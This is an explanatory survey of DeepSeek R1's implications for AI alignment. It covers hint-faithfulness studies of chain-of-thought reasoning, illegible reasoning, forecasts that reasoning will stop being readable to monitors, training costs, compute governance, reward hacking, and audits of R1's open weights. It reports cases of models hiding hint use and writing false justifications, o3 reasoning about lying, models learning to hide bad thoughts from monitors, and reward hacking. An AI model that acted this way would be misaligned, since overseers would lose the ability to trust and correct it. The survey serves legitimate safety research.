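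Anthropic published less encouraging results in April 2025. It gave R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet several kinds of hint, some right and some wrong, and checked that the models had used them. R1 mentioned the hint 39% of the time on average, and Claude 25%. When the prompt told the model it had gained unauthorized access to the answer, R1 mentioned this only 19% of the time and Claude 41%. The unfaithful chains of thought were substantially longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

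Anthropic also tried to make the reasoning more faithful by training an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on harder math and programming problems, scoring only the results. Faithfulness rose at first, then leveled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, a harder science test. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. Claude learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned using the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. It often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer.

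These results show that a clean chain of thought doesn't prove that a model behaved well. They are weaker evidence on whether a model could carry out a complicated plan without writing any of it down. A researcher argued on LessWrong that following a hint takes so little thought that a model can do it in a single forward pass (one run through the network, which produces one token). Working out how to deceive its developers without getting caught, the researcher argued, might take many dependent steps, which today's models would have to write out. Anthropic likewise acknowledged that its questions were too easy to require a chain of thought.

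*Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but a helpful one in fewer than 2%. The helpful hints still affected R1, which rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of reasoning models, R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time.

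| Study | Hint or cue | How often R1 acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | A professor's opinion | 59% |
| | A long argument for one option | 34% |
| | A black square beside the answer | 25% |
| | An answer inserted as the model's own | 6% |
| | "Are you sure?" | near 0% |
| Anthropic | Average over all hint types | 39% |
| | Unauthorized access to the answer | 19% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Strong harmful hint | 94.6% |
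| | Helpful hint | under 2% |
| *Lie to Me* | Overall | 74.8% |

The kind of hint explains much of the spread. Chua and Evans's five rates in the table average about 25%, so their headline figure of 59% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 39%. The model probably also mentions a hint more often when the hint conflicts with its own working, because it has to resolve the conflict and usually does so in writing, whereas a correct hint just makes the rest of the work easier.

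*Lie to Me* gives three likely reasons why its results differ from Anthropic's: its hints were more explicit, its judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the version of R1 it accessed online may have changed. R1 therefore has no single faithfulness rate that a developer could rely on. The figures do support the conclusion that R1 acknowledges such influences far more often than V3 does, but often leaves out the ones a monitor would most need to know about.

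### The legibility study and its correction

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), by a researcher who posts on LessWrong as Jozdien, was the broadest early test of legibility. It covered 14 models and used GPT-4o to grade how hard their reasoning was to read. R1, R1-Zero and Qwen's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer, while Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Harder questions produced less legible reasoning. When Jozdien cut off the reasoning where it became illegible, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested that the illegible text helped the models answer correctly.

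R1-Zero's average illegibility score was 4.59 and R1's was 4.30. The grader described texts scoring 5 as moderately legible. QwQ scored 3.78, and the models distilled from R1 scored about 3.3. Taken at face value, the small gap between R1-Zero and R1 meant that DeepSeek's language reward and its thousands of readable examples had done almost nothing to make R1's reasoning more legible.

The R1 figure turned out to be unreliable. R1 is an open-weights model, so many companies host it, and some of them set it up badly. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a great deal and usually found it fluent, suspected that Jozdien's host was one of these. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 GPQA questions, three times each, but with a different host:

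| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response from the new host scored above 5. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new host's. This gain in accuracy counts against the possibility that the new host was running a damaged model that happened to be more readable.

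Jozdien accepted that a bad setup had distorted the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but pointed out that a model could still be making some use of illegible text, even if clear reasoning would have worked better. The 53% drop doesn't settle this, because cutting off a chain of thought also removes any sensible reasoning that would have come later.

The similar scores for R1-Zero and R1 are therefore no longer good evidence that DeepSeek's fixes failed. The re-run covered only R1, so it can't show how large the true difference is. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes another researcher's similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and the limits of using a language model as the judge.

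### Does reasoning drift away from English by default?

The strangest published reasoning came from OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* describes transcripts, released by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, in which o3 wrote about "synergy customizing illusions" while deciding to lie about scientific data. In 2026, LessWrong writers argued over whether reinforcement learning leads to reasoning like this unless developers prevent it.

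In *the unintelligibility is ours* (2026), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn examined the idea that models are inventing a compressed language to solve problems in fewer tokens. The test case was DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model whose training penalized long reasoning. Its chains of thought get terser as they go on, dropping verbs and spaces and shortening names, but the shorthand doesn't save tokens. "Dog" is one token, while V3.2's abbreviation "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and would have taken 89 written out in full.

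1a3orn also discussed a spelling mistake that another LessWrong user had pointed out. A language model had written a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, which a language model doesn't do. The most likely explanation is that the model was imitating the hasty notes of bilingual people. These examples give good reason to doubt the compressed-language theory, but they are too few to rule it out.

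Bronson Schoen, who had worked on the study of o3's reasoning, replied that people could be worried without believing that models would develop a new language. Words can gradually take on new meanings when nothing keeps their meanings fixed, much as private notes become unreadable to everyone else. Schoen thought this semantic drift happens by default when training rewards only answers. The endless repetitions in o3's reasoning seemed to come from later safety training, but words had already changed meaning before that. Schoen argued that developers of models with readable reasoning had probably trained it to be readable, as DeepSeek did after seeing R1-Zero's.

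nostalgebraist thought o3's hard-to-read reasoning looked like an exception. Reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and several other model families was much closer to ordinary English, even in models more capable than o3. nostalgebraist suggested that a good starting point might be enough to keep reasoning readable during reinforcement learning, and that flawed training might explain o3. 1a3orn similarly suspected that OpenAI's later models had picked up o3's habits from training on its transcripts, and expected the company to remove these habits eventually because they bring no benefit.

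The two sides also disagreed about what counted as evidence. nostalgebraist complained that Schoen had cited R1 as illegible and then, when others found it legible, attributed that to DeepSeek's countermeasures. The complaint is fair, but Schoen was also right that a model trained to write clearly isn't evidence of what happens without such training. The same problem applies to Claude, because although Anthropic has said that it stopped rewarding the reasoning directly from Claude 4.5 onward, those models first learned from the reasoning of earlier ones.

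R1-Zero is a cleaner case because DeepSeek gave it neither readable examples nor a reward for sticking to one language. It mixed languages, so rewarding correct answers alone didn't preserve normal writing. But nostalgebraist found it far more legible than o3, and R1-Zero was trained for only 10,400 steps. This is evidence of mild drift, but it doesn't show whether longer training would make the reasoning impossible to follow.

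Newer evidence from OpenAI's models is mixed. A commenter pointed out that Apollo Research had found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times GPT-5's share. But the foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more common when the model got stuck in repetitive loops. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train one base model for a long time from several starting points, with and without a reward for readability. Nobody in the dispute could point to such an experiment.

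### Kokotajlo's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had long argued for keeping chains of thought faithful, predicted on LessWrong in March 2025 that within a few years, researchers would find that much larger reinforcement learning runs turn chains of thought into an alien language optimized for efficiency. He also predicted they would find that models perform better when they reason in "neuralese", internal signals that carry more information than words. Companies would then have to give up readable reasoning or fall behind, unless they and governments agreed to keep it. He expected most or all companies to give it up.

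He was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which advised developers not to train directly on the chain of thought, because penalizing bad thoughts mostly teaches a model to hide them.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company's ability to rely on monitoring its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing". Pachocki gave three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, much of which developers have to supervise. Second, models have become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do more without writing anything down, which weakens the argument that a complicated plan would have to appear in the text. Pachocki did not list models reasoning in an alien language as a reason.

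Kokotajlo was therefore right that readable reasoning would become less useful for oversight, but OpenAI's account doesn't support the mechanism he expected. Nor has the company openly chosen performance over readability. Pachocki says that OpenAI still tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, and hopes to combine reading it with directly monitoring the network's internal activity. The commercial pressure Kokotajlo described is still there, though, and reasoning can become less informative while remaining in good English if the model no longer needs to write its plans down.

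## What cheap reasoning training meant for alignment priorities

DeepSeek charged about $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, about 27 times less than the $15 and $60 OpenAI charged for o1. The saving on a whole task also depended on how many tokens each model used. On ARC Prize's puzzles, R1 cost $0.06 a question, about seven times less than the $0.43 for o1 at its lowest setting. On PlanBench, a test of planning, R1 cost 21 times less than the preview version of o1 but five times more than Claude Sonnet, which used far fewer tokens and did badly.

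For alignment researchers, the cost of making R1 mattered more, because it determined who else could make something similar. DeepSeek gave no figure in January 2025. Mowshowitz, who had asked Claude for an estimate, guessed that DeepSeek had spent $2 million to $3 million on computing to turn V3 into R1. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* later gave a total of $294,000, assuming that an Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour:

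| | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek ran 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 more hours to train R1. This training cost about 5% as much as the final training run of the base model, V3-Base, which DeepSeek had priced at about $5.6 million. The cost of the reasoning training excludes V3-Base, staff, and preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Mowshowitz's estimate was still seven to ten times too high when compared on the same basis.

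Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought V3 was more impressive than R1 but that even V3's cost was unsurprising. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published nine days after R1's release, he estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. He also judged V3 to be weaker than the leading US models of a year earlier, by an amount equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. Combining the two estimates, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. He also pointed to reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei runs a competitor and had an interest in playing down DeepSeek's achievement, but he was right to distinguish the cost of one training run from the cost of being able to do it.

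### Releasing a base model releases a reasoner

Mowshowitz concluded from R1 that once a good base model exists, many organizations can quickly and cheaply make a reasoning version of it. He combined this with two older points about open weights, that nobody can recall them after publication and that users can easily remove whatever safety behavior the developer trained in. A company that publishes a strong base model therefore also publishes, in effect, a reasoning model without safeguards, even if it never meant to build one.

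As further evidence, he cited Sky-T1, a reasoning model that a Berkeley group had trained for $450. But the group used 17,000 training examples derived from another reasoning model's work. The $450 figure shows how cheap distillation is once somebody has built a reasoning model, and is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning from scratch would cost.

DeepSeek's later cost figure supports the rule better and makes it stronger than Mowshowitz knew. The rule still depends on the base model, since DeepSeek's early attempts with small models failed. Amodei expected companies to raise their spending on this kind of reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. Someone with $300,000 could make a reasoning version, but it would not match those companies' results. Mowshowitz claimed only that the improvement would be at least comparable to R1's over V3. An improvement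 of that size matters for safety testing, because a developer who checks only the base model for dangerous abilities before publishing it will underestimate what users can soon do with it.

### Would hardware still decide who has powerful AI?

Many proposals for governing AI rely on controlling chips, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of them, few companies make them, and governments can track or restrict their sale. In a note on R1 in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, Hoogland argued that this approach, often called compute governance, was losing its basis. DeepSeek had distilled strong mathematical reasoning into a 7-billion-parameter model that runs on ordinary hardware. Hoogland expected "proliferation by default", in which advanced abilities spread widely and hardware restrictions do much less to stop them, though he acknowledged that training still needed industrial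 amounts of computing. Outside the forums, Clark (2025) went further in *Import AI 397* with the headline "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed".

One commenter replied that even if everyone had the best models, some would have far more hardware to run them on. That advantage had grown with reasoning models, which give better answers when they run for longer. Another commenter argued that if everyone has similar models and algorithms, hardware is the main thing left to compete on.

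The first commenter also said that stock markets had barely reacted to R1. Within days, Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, and someone called the remark almost embarrassingly incorrect. Others disagreed about whether DeepSeek or a threatened tariff on Taiwanese chips had caused the drop. Amodei found the drop baffling, and Mowshowitz bought more Nvidia shares. The episode is poor evidence for either side, since investors may have sold because they expected less demand for chips or because other people were selling.

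Gwern expected reasoning models to widen the hardware gap. A company could spend heavily on the loop Gwern had described, in which solved problems train the next model, and then distill the result into something cheap enough to sell. Outsiders would see the cheap product but not how much computing went into it. Gwern therefore did not expect DeepSeek to overtake the leading American companies, and thought its shortage of capital might hurt it more under this approach than it had before.

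Amodei argued similarly that when a company finds a way to train the same model for half the money, it usually spends the same amount or more and gets a better model. Mowshowitz's round-up *DeepSeek* quoted the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown making the same point, that better algorithms and more computing complement each other. Amodei thought R1 had succeeded quickly because the method was new. Companies were still spending so little on reinforcement learning that several could afford to match one another, and he expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips. He thought China might smuggle tens of thousands but hardly millions, so export controls mattered more than ever.

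A commenter on *Dario Amodei*, the LessWrong post that linked to the essay, asked whether Amodei was deliberately ignoring R1-Zero, which ARC Prize considered more important than R1. Mowshowitz supported the export controls but was alarmed by Amodei's hope that the US could use AI to build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He was dismayed to hear this from a company founded to make AI safe.

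Hoogland was mostly asking whether anyone could stop an ability from spreading once it existed, while Amodei was mostly asking who would have the newest abilities first. Both could be right, in which case governments could use chips to influence who leads but not to keep last year's models from spreading.

In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, Lintz (2025) made a "small update" against compute governance but still called it a very important lever. Lintz worried that export controls might not take effect soon enough if powerful AI was only a few years away and China already had enough chips to build it. Lintz estimated that China was 3 to 12 months behind the US, while the usual estimate had been about two years. This smaller gap made a plan in which the US wins the race and then slows down look less realistic, and an international agreement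 more important.

### The dispute in late 2026

Developers did keep releasing cheap, capable open models. The programmer Willison (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weights model from July 2026 with 304 billion parameters. Its output tokens cost $0.27 per million, about an eighth of R1's price. It scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, at about $0.03 a task. The models that beat it, some of them also Chinese, cost between $0.40 and $3 a task. In August, DeepSeek launched a new version of its larger V4 Pro. Willison found that this version was available only as an online service at first, though the weights of the April version were public.

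This supports Hoogland's claim about the spread of existing abilities. It also counts against a broad reading of Amodei's "crossover point" claim, since many companies can still make good reasoning models. His prediction has held up better at the frontier, where the strongest models in late 2026 are American and the best Chinese open-weights models are some months behind.

A newer US rule may show whether hardware controls can widen that gap. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, so they did not have to import any. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a license if they are for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten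 Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

That forecast describes a worst case, and the rule is too new to have shown its effects. But it fits Lintz's position well. A leading Chinese lab apparently expects chip controls to slow its next models considerably, though the controls don't affect the weights that it and others have already published.

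### What should researchers work on?

Mowshowitz said that R1 hardly changed his short-term plan, and that readers should be suspicious of anyone who makes that claim. He wanted more visibility into what the large AI companies were training, better security, and groundwork for cooperation with China. He also urged researchers to speed up alignment work and look for methods compatible with open models. This is hard because a safeguard for an open model has to survive retraining by people who want to remove it.

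He had two specific worries about DeepSeek's recipe. AI developers often say that a model should be helpful, harmless and honest, but R1's final training stage rewarded only helpfulness and harmlessness, along with accuracy. The accuracy reward doesn't make up for the lack of an honesty reward, because a blind guess on a multiple-choice question sometimes earns it, while admitting ignorance never does.

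His other worry was that the training loop had no natural place for people. DeepSeek used its models to help write and judge the data that trained their successors, and he thought adding human oversight would disrupt the process and cost a lot. Human annotators reworked the starter examples for R1, but they could not have followed the main loop. In DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run, more than 10,000 steps of 512 rollouts each produced over five million rollouts.

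Lintz was more willing to change plans. The post covered seven developments, including DeepSeek, the new Trump administration and forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive sooner. Lintz advised people to give less weight to projects that would take many years to produce results. Even someone who gave only a 30% chance to AGI within four years might reasonably prioritize that case, because it would come soonest and preparing for it often sacrifices little if AGI arrives later.

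Lintz's recommendations included demonstrations of dangerous abilities or misaligned behavior and more effort to explain the risks to the public. Lintz also recommended taking jobs inside the leading companies, expecting them to keep their best models internal for longer and leave outside researchers with little to contribute.

Commenters challenged several of these premises. One argued that DeepSeek should *lengthen* forecasts, because investors would stop funding expensive new products if rivals could copy them and give them away, as would happen in the drug industry. Another replied that demand for a drug is limited, whereas people would find new uses for AI as it got cheaper. The first commenter doubted this, saying that a tenfold price cut had brought in few new customers and that the main obstacle was unreliable answers. Investors have not retreated so far. Reuters reported in *Bank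 of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

Some commenters disputed the case for working inside a company on factual grounds. One saw no trend towards longer internal use before release, and estimated from Amodei's essay that Anthropic had held Claude 3.5 Sonnet for two to nine months, compared with about seven for GPT-4. But the commenter added that the gap in *ability* between internal and public models could still grow if AI sped up research. Another, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that open models had moved closer to the frontier over the previous year, and that researchers inside the companies mostly had worse conditions for their work than those outside. Lintz answered that insiders would be valuable later, when companies close to AGI locked everything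 down. In the short run, R1 supports the objection, since it gave outsiders a near-frontier model to experiment on.

A third critic told Lintz that the short forecasts came from an echo chamber. The argument that followed was partly about what counts as AGI. The critic thought people were using the word for systems that handle standard tasks with quick, clear feedback, and that such systems fell well short of what people should fear. Other LessWrong writers had raised a similar doubt about checkable problems when discussing R1. Lintz's advice depends heavily on whether the short forecasts are right, because a demonstration or a job at a lab is a better choice than slow theoretical work mainly if time is short.

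### Reward hacking

DeepSeek gave reward hacking as its reason for training R1-Zero without a learned reward model. A commenter on Hoogland's note about R1 brought this up and asked what reward hacking looks like in practice.

Another commenter replied by citing OpenAI's work on training a model to summarize posts. People compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and OpenAI then trained the summarizer to score highly on the reward model. A little training produced a clear, informative summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics, but after far too much training the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and became steadily less coherent. The reward model gave such text high scores, while human readers rated it poorly.

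The commenter explained this with the paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A reward model is accurate on the kind of text that people rated. As training changes the summarizer, it starts to write text unlike the rated examples, and the reward model's errors on that text can be large. Training then reinforces whatever text the reward model mistakenly scores too high. A low average error on the original examples doesn't prevent this.

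The usual remedy is to subtract a drift penalty, much like GRPO's, from the reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{model}} - \lambda D$$

Here $r_{\text{model}}$ is the reward model's score, $D$ is the amount of drift, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength. In the gymnastics example, $D$ was 9 for the good summary and 260 for the garbled one. If $\lambda$ were 0.05, the penalties would be 0.45 and 13, so the garbled summary would win only if the reward model scored it at least 12.55 points higher. The commenter said the penalty works fairly well in practice, but that some papers had found it doesn't always make the result safe.

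DeepSeek's drift penalty was very weak, so R1-Zero depended on fixed checks to prevent reward hacking. Alignment researchers can rarely use such checks because they have no answer key for honesty or good judgment. They usually have to train for these qualities with a learned reward model or a human rater, and a model can learn to get high scores from either without having the qualities. Cheap reinforcement learning therefore helped capabilities more directly than it helped alignment. Fixed checks are also imperfect, since a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

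### What researchers did with the open weights

R1's release also gave researchers outside the companies something to study. Five days later, the LessWrong user henry published *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a search for "glitch" tokens, entries in a model's vocabulary that make it behave strangely. Researchers had found them in GPT-2 and GPT-3, but apparently nobody had looked in DeepSeek's models. The author took V3's published vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, removed those with nonstandard characters, and asked V3 twice to repeat each of the remaining 70,698.

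Many of the glitch tokens were fragments that normally occur only inside a longer word. V3 turned "CHANTABILITY" into "MERCHANTABILITY". Others had odder effects, and when the author asked who "John Nameeee" was, V3 read the name as John McCain or John the Baptist, among others. A large group came from Cebuano and other Philippine languages. R1 sometimes mistook a glitch token for the marker that ends its reasoning, and stopped reasoning in a confused state. This matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought.

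The author described the work as about a day of experiments. They left out nearly all the Chinese vocabulary. A commenter pointed out that the quotation marks in the test prompts had changed how the text was split, which hid some glitch tokens. Another said the results couldn't show whether DeepSeek's models had more of these tokens than GPT or Llama.

In *Auditing AI Bias*, Rager and Bau (2025) used R1's open weights to investigate censorship. In normal use, R1 declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Rager and Bau examined its reasoning more directly than DeepSeek's app allows and found that the model had a good deal of information about the protests. It also produced lists of subjects it was supposed to avoid. The English lists named specific subjects, such as Falun Gong and Taiwanese independence, while the Chinese lists covered government or Communist Party misconduct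 in general.

Rager and Bau cautioned that they didn't yet understand how such lists relate to the model's behavior. A model that has read about Chinese censorship could write a plausible list that reveals nothing about its own training. The finding that R1 withheld knowledge is more secure. Mowshowitz had noticed that the strictest censorship came from a separate layer on DeepSeek's own service, and had seen a locally run copy answer a question about Tiananmen properly. Outsiders could distinguish that layer from the model's own censorship only because they had the weights. Rager and Bau praised DeepSeek for allowing this and said that no other leading reasoning model was nearly as open to inspection. They also acknowledged that publishing an auditing method lets developers train their models to defeat it.

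Others wanted to build on R1. On 24 January, Dougherty (2025) wrote *on deepseek's r1* for a mailing list on "guaranteed safe AI", a research program that seeks mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. Dougherty found the spread of such models scary but saw a huge opportunity in fine-tuning R1 for formal verification, which involves writing computer-checkable proofs about software. Jacques Thibodeau, who was working on automating safety research, replied that he would love to talk to anyone attempting this.

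A proof checker would give a verifiable reward that is very hard to cheat, but it can't check whether the specification asks for the right thing, so the hardest part of alignment would remain. The thread was an invitation with no results, but the general approach has since worked at scale with a closed model. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries.
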